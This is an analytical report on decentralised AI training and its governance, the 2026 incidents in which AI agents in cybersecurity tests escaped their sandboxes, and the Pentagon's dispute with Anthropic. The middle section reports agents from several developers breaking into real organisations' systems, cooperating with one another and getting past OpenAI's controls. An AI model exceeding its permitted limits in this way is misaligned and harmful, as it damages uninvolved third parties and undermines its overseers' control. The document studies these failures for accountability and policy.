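| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 37.5 | 72.3 |
| LLaMA-7B | 7 billion | 1 trillion | 35.1 | 78.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 46.9 | 81.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 45.3 | 78.6 |

Meta trained all three comparison models centrally and released them in 2023, so INTELLECT-1 was roughly level with models more than a year old. Epoch AI judges it about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, which Alibaba trained with a similar amount of computing at about the same time. On that comparison, spreading the training wasted little computing. But Alibaba's model has less than a sixth of the weights, so a hospital that wanted summaries of this quality could run it far more cheaply.

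### The runs of 2025 and 2026

Prime Intellect's next project used reinforcement learning, which gave its contributors an easier job. In this method, a model attempts many problems, a program scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. Most of the computing goes into writing the attempts, which each contributor can do alone, occasionally receiving new weights and sending back text. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes using this method on a model with 32 billion weights. Epoch AI counts more than 800 contributing machines and estimates that writing the attempts took four times as much computing as updating the weights. But the contributors were refining QwQ-32B, which Alibaba had already trained. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, mention tests in which INTELLECT-2 did worse than QwQ-32B, though they could not tell whether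 distributed training was the cause.

Prime Intellect then trained INTELLECT-3 centrally.

Other groups have continued to train models from scratch over the internet. Nous Research, another American start-up, produced Consilience, with 40 billion weights. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) later reported that a saved version from Consilience's first run scored 24.2 on MMLU, no better than guessing. The paper's own model, from the company Covenant AI, scored 67.1, slightly above the 65.6 of Meta's LLaMA-2-70B, which is of similar size and was trained on nearly twice as much text. On HellaSwag, Covenant AI's model scored 80.6 and Meta's scored 84.3. Covenant-72B is therefore by far the strongest evidence that internet training can match a central run of similar size, but LLaMA-2 was nearly three years old by then.

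Pluralis Research has the most unusual design. DiLoCo requires each participant to hold a whole copy of the model, which rules out most home computers. Pluralis instead split its model into seven consecutive groups of layers. Each machine handles one group and passes its heavily compressed results to a machine with the next. Pluralis-8B trained for 40 days on 330 contributed machines, most of them with consumer graphics cards. Contributors joined 669 times and left 607 times. The run achieved 63 percent as much training as a central cluster would have with the same computing power.

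By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six calculations per weight per training token. For Covenant-72B, that is 6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion, or about 4.8 × 10^23 calculations.

| Run | Published | Weights | Tokens | Calculations | Who could join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INTELLECT-1 | Late 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved contributors |
| Consilience, first run | 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved contributors |
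| Covenant-72B | March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight B200 chips |
| Pluralis-8B | July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone, including owners of consumer cards |

Training Llama 3.1, which Meta released in 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 calculations, 80 times as many as Covenant-72B. In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest models, such as xAI's Grok 4, used about 1,000 times as much computation as the largest training runs over the internet. Covenant-72B falls within the range Epoch AI gave for those earlier runs, so it did little to narrow the gap.

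Training runs over the internet have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and frontier runs about fivefold. If both rates continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI doubts that their organisers can find enough computers this decade. At its peak, the largest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, could have supplied about 2 × 10^25 calculations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation. The Bitcoin network, which pays its members, has about $30 billion worth of equipment, and the same sum would buy enough AI chips to train a frontier model. The limit on internet training therefore probably depends on whether anyone finds a way to pay contributors.

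### One company with several sites

The largest AI companies also train models across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. Reports often call this decentralised, but Kryś and colleagues suggest calling it "distributed" when one organisation coordinates the work across distant sites, and keeping "decentralised" for runs in which a community provides the computers and nobody is in charge.

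These companies have enough money and chips but struggle to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* cites the head of NextEra, the largest American utility, who thought that some sites could readily support one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". A company could instead build smaller data centres near power stations with a few hundred megawatts to spare, and link them with its own fibre-optic cables.

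Similar software can train a model across one company's sites or across machines with many owners. A company that links its own sites still owns the machines, keeps the weights and is responsible for the result. If one of its buildings burns down, it can continue training in the others, but a government that wants to stop the training still needs to order only one company to do so.

### Checking work by strangers

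INTELLECT-1 avoided most of the trust problem by accepting only approved contributors and connecting them through a private network. An earlier volunteer project also used a list of approved members and assumed their calculations were correct, according to *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026).

Anyone could help train Covenant-72B, and contributors earned rewards through a blockchain network called Bittensor. The rewards also gave people a reason to cheat, for example by copying someone else's update. To guard against this, the project used a system called Gauntlet, in which a program called the validator scored the updates and decided which ones to use.

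The validator gives each contributor particular text to train on. It then tries out the contributor's update and measures how much the model's prediction error falls on a sample of that text and on a sample of other text. An honest contributor's update might lower the error by 0.004 on the assigned text and by 0.003 on the other text. A copied update might lower it by 0.002 and 0.003, because its original author was training on different text. Gauntlet gives a negative score to an update that helps more on other text than on the assigned text.

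The validator then picks at most 20 updates to average and scales them to a similar size, so an update 50 times as large as the rest still has only about a twentieth of the influence. On average, about 24 contributors were active at a time, and the run used updates from 17 of them.

Lidin and colleagues reduce the computation needed for checking by fully testing only some contributors in each round, on a small amount of text. The others get quick checks, such as whether their copy of the model is up to date. If the validator fully tested a fifth of the contributors each round, someone who cheated in ten rounds would have an 11 percent chance of avoiding a full test every time. Someone who cheated only once would have an 80 percent chance of avoiding one. Gauntlet keeps a running ranking, which helps against persistent cheats but much less against a single bad update.

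Even a full test measures only average error on ordinary text, so an update could reduce that error while also teaching the model to behave badly in some rare situation. Developers with their own staff and machines face the same risk, whether from a mistake or sabotage, but they know who had access. Covenant-72B's records identify contributors by network numbers, which can change owners.

Pluralis relies partly on a program called the Authorizer, which verifies a contributor's software before letting the machine in. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect developed a scheme called TOPLOC to verify that contributors had used the right model to write their text, the same check that a customer would want to make on a host. A program can also check the answer to a mathematics problem, whoever wrote it, so INTELLECT-2's kind of training is easier to open to strangers than training from scratch.

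### Rules that depend on large sites and one developer

Many AI rules apply only to models trained with a great deal of computation. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) lists the main ones. The European Union requires safety evaluations for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 calculations, and California requires transparency and incident reports from developers that train models with more than 10^26. These thresholds apply wherever the training takes place, but they are easier to enforce if training a model of that size requires a building visible to satellites and enough power for a utility to notice.

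Kryś and colleagues argue that spread-out training weakens this in several ways. A developer could divide one large job among several cloud companies so that each sees only a small customer, which they call compute structuring. Governments would find it harder to detect a large run. And if a peer-to-peer network trained and ran a model, perhaps no one could switch it off, because the remaining machines would reorganise themselves whenever one left.

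Kryś and colleagues point out that even when a developer has published the weights, running a very large model for many users still requires expensive chips, usually in a data centre, where a government can intervene. A network that spread the running as well as the training across many owners would also remove that chance to intervene.

Rahman's simulations suggest that a well-funded developer could exceed existing thresholds with hardware too dispersed for proposed registration rules to catch. He works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours strict limits on AI, and his result comes from a model, not an actual run. His remedies include protecting whistleblowers, tracking chips, examining companies' accounts, and registering clusters by memory as well as speed. Kryś and colleagues want cloud companies to identify their customers and share information, and say this work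 is moving too slowly. They also expect export controls on chips to remain useful, because the new methods reduce traffic between chips, not the number of chips needed.

How urgent this is depends on which kind of run a government is worried about. Community projects are far below the compute thresholds. Covenant-72B used about a twentieth of the European threshold and a two-hundredth of the Californian one, so the stricter duties would not apply even if one company had trained it in a single building. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reached a similar view in 2025. It is more plausible that one rich organisation would evade the rules by hiding a large run, but investigators would then at least have a single organisation to look for.

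Spreading training across many owners can also make it hard to apply rules that depend on one responsible developer. Covenant AI designed the Covenant-72B run and published the weights, so it would presumably bear the European duties for that model. But suppose 330 strangers train a model with no company behind it, and a hospital uses the model for its summaries. None of the contributors chose the training text, tested the model or promised the hospital anything, so it would be unclear who was responsible if a summary omitted an allergy. A regulator that asked for the technical documentation might find that no one had written any.

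### Does it remove the single owner?

Jaghouar and colleagues accept that central training is more efficient and easier to coordinate. But they argue that a few companies and governments are gaining control of the computers needed for the best models, which makes the technology easier to capture or misuse. If many owners could pool their machines, the resulting models would have no single owner and no single point of failure. How dangerous a concentration of power would be is a larger question, and it is more pressing for proposals for a single AGI project.

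The runs have delivered part of the promised resilience to failure. Pluralis-8B kept training even though contributors joined or left more than once an hour on average, and Covenant-72B quickly replaced those who left. But the organisers' own services were much harder to replace. All of Covenant-72B's contributors exchanged updates through storage from one company, Cloudflare. Pluralis ran a single Authorizer, so if it had failed, nobody new could have joined.

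The organisers have kept control of these projects, and contributors could decide only whether to take part. Prime Intellect chose INTELLECT-1's design and training text, and refined the model afterwards with a few partner companies. Covenant-72B's designers changed the training schedule when too few people joined, and did the final training of the chat version themselves. Taking part in Covenant-72B also required at least eight B200 chips, which few individuals own.

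Venture capitalists also fund start-ups in this field and expect a return. Kryś and colleagues estimated in 2025 that these start-ups had raised about $145 million from them. By October 2026 Prime Intellect was selling training, inference and computing power. That month Thomas, Müller and Karten (2026), in *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust*, reported that the company had rebuilt its coding agent with more than 200 billion tokens from GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from another developer.

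Openness doesn't require many owners either. In September 2026 the non-profit Open Athena began training a model with 535 billion weights on computing power donated by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife. According to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), the public can follow the run live, and the project publishes its code, experiments and training logs. The project planned to process 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. Because the model uses only 23 billion weights for each token, this would take about 2.5 × 10^24 calculations, five times Covenant-72B's total. Researchers can inspect this model more fully than most, though the project depended on a single donor.

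Kryś and colleagues think decentralised training may have an advantage with private data. A group of hospitals could each train on its own patient records and share only the changes to the weights, so the records would never leave the hospital, though the changes might still reveal something about them. INTELLECT-1, Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B all used public text, so none of them has tested this advantage.

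Pluralis has the most ambitious plan for ownership. Each contributor holds only a piece of the model, and Avraham and colleagues hope this will let the contributors own it together and share what it earns. In the 2026 run, Pluralis's own services saved the state of the model as it trained, so the company could presumably assemble all of it. If a later version prevented this, no thief could steal the full weights from one machine, but the hospital couldn't keep its own copy either. It would depend on the network for every summary, and the network's members would need a way to make decisions such as whether to retire the version the hospital had tested. Under Hart's theory, the owner makes such decisions, but 330 joint owners would first have to agree.

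## The 2026 test breaches: safety testing in-house and by outside firms

Developers can bring in outsiders to test a model as well as to train or run it. Before a release, they test how much damage the model could do if someone misused it. In a typical cybersecurity test, the model works as an agent inside a sandbox, a closed network of made-up companies, and has to break into their systems and find a hidden piece of information. Testers usually switch off the public version's safeguards to measure what the model itself can do, so little else protects outside systems if the model can reach them from the sandbox.

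In 2026, sandboxes failed during tests of models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, and agents got into the systems of real organisations that had not agreed to take part. OpenAI ran one of these tests entirely in-house. The other cases in the table involved environments from Irregular, an Israeli security company that tests models for competing developers.

| Test | Who built the environment | Who ran the test | Who noticed | When affected organisations heard | When the public heard | Who accepted blame |
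| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's own; breach on 11–13 July | OpenAI | OpenAI | Hugging Face, then OpenAI on 19 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Anthropic's, from April | Irregular | Anthropic and Irregular | Anthropic, 23 July | 27 July, except one it could not reach | 30 July | Anthropic, later Irregular |
| OpenAI's with Irregular; date unpublished | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | Date unpublished | 4 August | Irregular |
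| Meta's; date unpublished | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular, which told Meta in late July | Date unpublished | 5 August | Irregular |
| Google's, in May | Irregular | Irregular | Irregular, which told Google in late July | Date unpublished | 18 September | Irregular |

### A test that OpenAI ran itself

OpenAI built the sandbox, ran the test and had authority over everyone involved, but it missed the trouble for weeks. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), one of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was exchanging messages with others and that agents were breaking the rules by reaching the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. In its technical report, OpenAI says on-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that the test did not have to stop.

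A week later the agents' activity knocked out an internal service. The security team took it offline, revoked the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses it knew about, and OpenAI resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day agents were back on the internet. Coase's manager can settle a problem by giving an order only if the manager knows about it, and the leaders of the July response had not understood that agents were cooperating, although colleagues had seen signs of it in May and June.

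Hugging Face caught and stopped the intruders, then announced the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm went off. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, points out that OpenAI learned of its role when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and found that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were involved on 20 July and told the public on 21 July. That was quick, but the public disclosure came 24 days after the alarm on 27 June.

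OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

OpenAI sought an outside view from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an independent research firm. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. Their 91-page analysis is more than twice as long as OpenAI's own report and concentrates on how the agents worked together. The dates exclude what OpenAI's staff saw in May and decided on 27 June, so the public depends mainly on the company's own account of those events.

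### Four developers, one outside firm

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that within a day the company had found six runs in which Claude got into the systems of three real organisations, the earliest in April. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity tests on the day the review began. It managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

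The two firms seem to have run these tests together. The environment was Irregular's, as NPR (2026) also reported, but Anthropic wrote the prompt that told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic says its outside partners create some tests and help run them. Neither company knew the machines were connected to the internet, and Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding between them.

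One of the made-up target companies also had the same name as a real website. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes this to human error. It says the instructions told models where in the sandbox to find the target, while Anthropic says its prompt set no limits on where Claude could look. Both statements can be true, and either company could have added that everything else was off limits. Anthropic thinks clearly stating what was in and out of bounds would probably have kept Claude off the internet.

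Irregular then told its other customers. OpenAI (2026) says it heard on 29 July, two days after Anthropic alerted Irregular. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta gave few details and, as Fortune (2026) reported, promised a full retrospective.

The companies also differed over how much responsibility to accept. Anthropic said it was approaching the repairs as if it alone were responsible, even though it had shared the work. OpenAI and Meta pointed to Irregular's configuration, and Google emphasised that its model had stopped once it identified the targets as real. Politicians were less willing to let developers blame their suppliers. In an August letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office (2026) called misconfigurations with testing partners unacceptable when the stakes were this high.

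If the real business with the unlucky name had been the hospital, it would have had no contract with Irregular or any developer, so it could not have relied on their promises about safe testing. It would have had to bring a claim under general law, perhaps against two companies that each blamed the other. It might never have found out about the intrusion, just as at least two of the organisations in the Anthropic case had not.

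### What the boundary changed

A second company can make a test safer if both companies check it. Suppose a careful check finds an open internet connection 90 percent of the time. If the developer and the tester both check independently, they will both miss it only 1 percent of the time. But if each checks only half the time because it assumes the other has already done so, each has a 45 percent chance of finding it, and both will miss it about 30 percent of the time (0.55 × 0.55). One company that always checked would miss it 10 percent of the time.

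A contract can settle who checks what, but SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* argues that current contracts mostly describe the particular test and not the tester's underlying systems. It suggests keeping a record of each test, much as software companies record which version they installed, how they configured it and who approved it. A customer could then learn months later whether a faulty set-up had affected its own tests.

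Finding such a fault afterwards is hard. Irregular says the models strayed in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. The logs of a hacking test look suspicious even when nothing is wrong. If staff had read a random 1 percent of Anthropic's 141,006 runs, they would have opened about 1,410 transcripts and had only a 6 percent chance of seeing any of the six bad ones. Confirming before each test that the connection was closed would have taken much less work. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, says in Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* that the repair was straightforward and took less than a day.

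Irregular was also the kind of chokepoint Cen and colleagues describe. Its leaky environment exposed four competing developers, whereas a mistake in one developer's own sandbox would probably have affected only that developer. But a shared tester can also pass a warning between developers. Anthropic told Irregular on a Monday, and OpenAI knew by the Wednesday. In-house testers at rival companies have no such routine connection, and Anthropic began its own review only because OpenAI had disclosed its own incident publicly.

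OpenAI's agents got past controls OpenAI had put in place, while the agents in Irregular's environment used a connection that should not have been there. Irregular's error was therefore the more basic one, but OpenAI's breach went further, because its agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems and later gained control of some of OpenAI's own. To judge which arrangement is safer, one would also need to know how many tests each had run without trouble and how capable the models were.

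Public testers can make mistakes too. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, gave agents internet access in a test that began on 25 July so that they could work more like human attackers. OpenAI says that AISI found 19 events in which models from OpenAI and another developer went beyond the test's limits. The instructions listed which systems were in and out of bounds but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. A clear list of targets may therefore help less than Anthropic hopes.

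AISI caught the problem quickly. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and its staff contained the activity within about an hour. AISI told OpenAI on 3 August and published a statement the next day. It also changed its testing protocols, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026).

### Disclosure on the customer's schedule

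The public heard about Google's tests last. Irregular told Google about the incidents in late July, but Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google confirmed them only after The Wall Street Journal asked. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, contrasts this delay with the single fault behind all four developers' disclosures. Google had already told the three affected businesses and the federal authorities.

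Google argued that its model had done no damage and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which researchers look for security weaknesses and report them to the owner. But companies that offer bounties invite this testing, and the three businesses had not. Yeni Şafak's *Google confirms AI model breached three real companies in May test* quotes Jack Cable, head of the AI security start-up Corridor, objecting that models were carrying out real attacks outside their permitted limits. Even if Google's agent had caused no harm, other developers could have used an earlier announcement to check their own tests.

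Irregular could have disclosed the full extent of the incidents in August, because it knew which customers it had told. On 7 August it would not say whether they had affected clients other than OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. Later that month it published a statement, which it said it had timed to follow public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google had not yet commented. In September, Irregular linked the Google incidents to the same testing problems, according to Bangla Mirror News' *Gemini hacks 3 company's system during cybersecurity test* (2026).

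The statement gave neither the total number of incidents nor their dates. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that an outside reader could not disprove anything in the statement. AISI, by contrast, had named the models, counted the incidents, said when it detected them and promised an independent review. Unlike AISI, Irregular has paying customers to lose, and a tester that announced its customers' failures without permission might not be hired again.

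### When the tested company pays the tester

The developer usually chooses the tester, pays it, agrees the scope and sets the deadline. This creates a conflict of interest even if both are honest. A developer wants to get a good report and release its model soon, and a tester wants the next contract. If one tester asks for an extra week, the developer may prefer another that doesn't. Irregular says it typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations, and Lahav blamed time pressure as well as human error for the breaches.

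Thoroughness is also hard to write into a contract. A buyer can specify 5,000 simulations, but it is much harder to specify how imaginative the tester must be or how seriously it must take an odd result. The accuracy of a host's summaries is non-contractible in the same way, but with testing, the buyer may want less thoroughness than the public does.

A developer that controls publication can also hide unfavourable reports. Suppose each of several testers has an 80 percent chance of finding a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent. A developer that hires one tester and always publishes the result has a 20 percent chance of a clean report on a dangerous model. A developer that hires three and publishes only the most favourable report has a 49 percent chance (1 − 0.8³). If it had to publish all three, the chance that every report missed the flaw would be less than 1 percent. Requiring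 developers to register every test before it starts and publish every result would remove the advantage of hiring several testers and choosing among their reports.

Under that rule, the developer would still choose the tester. An independent body could instead assign testers and pay them from a fund that all developers contribute to, so that a tester's income would not depend on pleasing the company it was examining. The body would need enough expertise to choose well, and the industry that financed it could put pressure on it. A smaller change would be to appoint testers for fixed terms of several years. A developer could not then drop a tester after one unwelcome report, though the tester would still want its appointment renewed.

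Testers also need some control over what they examine and what they publish. METR and Redwood could examine the Hugging Face breach only within the dates OpenAI set. According to OpenAI (2026), they agreed to publish the terms of their engagement as well as their findings, which at least lets readers see the limits. A stronger contract would let the tester follow evidence outside the agreed scope and publish after a fixed delay, without the developer's permission. The delay would give companies time to fix weaknesses before criminals read about them.

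An independent tester can still put bystanders at risk by running a careless test. AISI had no commercial reason to please OpenAI, yet AISI's agents still strayed outside their test. Bystanders need containment rules and someone who must compensate them when those rules fail. Senator Blunt Rochester's office asked for federal testing standards, containment requirements and disclosure duties. These would bind developers and testers whatever their contracts said.

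### What the companies have changed

After first halting cybersecurity tests, Anthropic also paused some training, tightened security and reorganised, according to OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a machine-written entry in a database of AI incidents. Anthropic planned an independent review by METR and was discussing giving METR access to all the transcripts and letting it question the relevant models. That access would be broader than the seven-day window OpenAI set, though Anthropic still chose the reviewer.

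OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model that had driven the attack, and said it would review how it and outside testers agree on scope, internet access, monitoring and incident reports. In mid-September it published a framework for reporting incidents, along with six earlier cases of misbehaviour by its models that it had not made public. Irregular disabled the affected test, expanded its manual review of what models do and set up a team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also promised a white paper on safe testing. Bloomberg reported that by November Lahav had still disclosed few technical details of what went wrong.

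On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also committed the company to embedding outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. An evaluator inside OpenAI in June could have learned of the messages in May and the alarm on 27 June, and could have argued for stopping the test. To do so, the evaluator would have needed access to internal incident records and the freedom to disagree in public.

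A tester can work inside a developer without being independent of it. Sequoia Capital, one of Irregular's investors, had already praised the firm for working inside leading developers, which it said gave Irregular "unprecedented access". That access makes a tester more useful but also more dependent, because a developer can put the tester out of business by withdrawing access.

On 29 September President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. An auditor could check things that a model tester normally does not, such as whether an alarm reaches someone with the authority to stop a test, or whether anyone has inspected a contractor's sandbox. But the accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. If each company can choose, pay and replace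 its own auditor, the auditor will have the same reasons as Irregular to keep its customer happy.

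## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a government that buys its AI

In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to pay Anthropic up to $200 million over two years to bring AI into its work. Eight months later it declared the company a supply chain risk and told its staff and contractors to stop using Claude in their work for the department. The two sides had disagreed over two uses of Claude that Anthropic would not allow. A government that doesn't build its own models has to buy them, and its suppliers may object to some of the ways it wants to use them.

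### From contract to ban

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the history, most of which neither side disputes. American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the government has called the Department of War since that September, used a special version, Claude Gov, through other companies' platforms. Anthropic obtained a Top Secret security clearance after 18 months of vetting.

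Claude Gov came with looser rules than the commercial product. By January 2026 the department could use it to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and collect some kinds of intelligence. The rules had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon chooses and attacks targets without a human decision.

In autumn 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. The department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and let it and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered his staff to put an "any lawful use" term in all the department's AI contracts.

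An Anthropic executive also questioned Claude's use in a military operation abroad when speaking to one of the department's software vendors. Press reports that Anthropic submitted to a court identified the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, that January, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that the company had no objection to the operation, but officials had begun to doubt that they could count on Claude.

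On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The first threat implied that Anthropic was a danger and the second that it was indispensable, an inconsistency Judge Lin later counted against the government. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving those that depended on it up to six months, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Within hours OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon.

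Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March, under two separate laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations and written the memo justifying the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on contract language, but they never signed. The department gave its units 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic challenged one designation in a court in California and the other directly in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

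| Date in 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 9 March | Anthropic files both cases |
| 26 March | Judge Lin temporarily blocks the measures before her in California |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the other designation during the case |
| 27 August | Judge Lin rules for Anthropic on four of its five claims |
| 25 September | Three judges of the D.C. Circuit rule 2–1 for the Pentagon |
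| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government opposes a rehearing |

According to Foretek (2026), the government argued that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. By early December the full court had not announced a decision. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. These reversals show that the full court is willing to overturn such rulings, but not how often it has declined to do so.

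Until then the Washington designation stands. On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms barred Claude from weapons development and battlefield management. But according to RedState, Anthropic had allowed weapons development, so Michael may have been describing the stricter commercial terms.

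### The argument over "any lawful use"

Every contract for a general-purpose model leaves most of the model's possible uses unmentioned. An "any lawful use" term lets the buyer decide on those uses, limited only by the law. In Hart's terms, the buyer gets the residual rights of control over use, even though the developer still owns the weights.

Hegseth defended the term by arguing that no vendor should hold a veto over the military. Unlike Amodei, officers answer to an elected president and to Congress. Commanders also need to know in advance what their tools will do. Michael testified that Anthropic had said at a December 2025 meeting that the department would have to call it for permission to make an exception to one of the exclusions. A commander with minutes to stop an incoming missile can't wait for a supplier's permission. Judge Lin pointed out that Anthropic had been offering to relax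 its rules, and found no evidence that it had sought any other part in military decisions.

Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another vendor. He thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to choose whom to kill. He also objected to its use for surveillance, arguing that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. An analyst could always read one person's public posts, but a model could read everyone's and compile a file on each person without any step being illegal.

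Time and testing could settle the dispute over weapons. If a later model proved reliable, Anthropic's reason for the exclusion would disappear, and the department is well placed to run the tests. The dispute over surveillance is about what the law should forbid, which testing cannot settle. The department would be doing the surveillance, so Congress or the courts would have to close any gap in the law.

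Anthropic also could do little to enforce either exclusion. It could not see how the department used Claude Gov, so it would have learned of a breach only from a leak or from one of the companies between it and the department.

### Two laws, two rulings

The California case concerned section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces. According to Lawfare, Congress passed it after a foreign intelligence service used a USB drive to get malicious software into classified networks. The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The two laws' definitions of a supply chain risk look similar.

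| | Section 3252 | FASCSA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might do it | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert a system | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted functions, extract data, or otherwise manipulate a product |
| Does it require a bad motive? | Yes, according to Judge Lin | No, according to two of three judges |
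| Result | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

Judge Lin read section 3252 as aimed at covert acts. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly for months, and she found no basis for inferring sabotage from stubborn negotiating. She wrote that asking probing questions or insisting on its terms does not make a supplier a potential adversary.

The Washington case depended on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the word should cover only malicious acts, because the words around it describe such acts. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the majority opinion in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), took the word in its plain sense. He reasoned that Anthropic deliberately alters how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks. He accepted that it does so "with noble intentions", as RedState reports, but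 thought its reasons irrelevant. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* summarises his reading as focusing on what a supplier does to a product's function, not why.

That reading is broad, because every developer shapes what its model will and won't do. The main remaining limits are that the Secretary must reasonably find a risk to national security and conclude that nothing less intrusive would deal with it. The court gave him wide latitude on both. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) adds that the judges would settle any ambiguity in the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that she thought Congress had meant to stop sabotage by foreign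 adversaries, and believed a contractor would now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the label.

The difference between the two statutes only partly explains why one designation fell and the other survived. Both courts also considered whether the government had punished Anthropic for its public statements. Judge Lin found that it had, citing among other things Michael's memo, which said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. The D.C. Circuit found no link between the speech and the designation, because Anthropic had refused a term that the department considered essential. The courts also disagreed about due process. Judge Lin held that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the ban, while the D.C. Circuit was satisfied with prompt notice and a chance to contest it afterwards. The courts were judging largely the same conduct, although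 Judge Lin was reviewing a broader set of measures, including the ban on all business with military contractors, which the government conceded had no basis in law.

She also found signs that officials had assembled their reasons after the decision. The department's rules call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company.

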